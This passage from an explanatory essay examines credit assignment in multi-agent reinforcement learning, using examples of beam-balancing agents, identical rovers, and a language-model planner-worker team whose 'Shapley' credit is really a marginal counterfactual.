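More accurate credit doesn't guarantee a better team. In one task in *COSAC* (2026), five agents take turns placing weighted blocks on a beam and earn a higher reward the closer it ends up to level. The COSAC method assigned credit with the smallest errors. When the placements were randomly jittered, it also earned more over the course of training than two rival methods, but its final reward was lower (0.977, compared with 0.980 and 0.989).

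### Why good training doesn't identify a true share

We can add any amount to an agent's reward without changing which action is best for it, provided that the amount doesn't depend on the agent's own action. For example, if the default for the crane operator is an idle crane, success earns a difference reward of almost exactly 1 and failure almost exactly 0. If the default is an equally skilled deputy, success earns 0 and failure −1. The gap is 1 in both cases, so both rewards favour the right slot equally. But the first default gives a successful operator all the credit, and the second gives none. We can't use training results to decide which of these defaults yields the operator's true share.

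Identical rovers are also a poor test of how to credit unlike parts. Each rover both chooses and acts, since it decides where to go and then drives there, and any rule that satisfies symmetry gives rovers equal credit when they do the same thing. Experiments with them therefore can't show whether a part that chooses deserves more credit than a part that acts.

A closer match is a team of language models in which a planner directs workers that use tools. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains such a team with a reward that combines overall accuracy, a credit for each agent's contribution and a check on tool use. It describes the contribution credit as a Shapley value, but a worker's credit is the score with that worker minus the score without it, which is a marginal counterfactual. The planner gets a scaled average of the workers' positive credits. If two workers could each have done the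 whole job, both counterfactuals are 0, and so is the planner's credit, even if its plan was essential. The planner's credit comes from a formula fixed in advance, so the scheme doesn't require testing what the workers would achieve without a planner.
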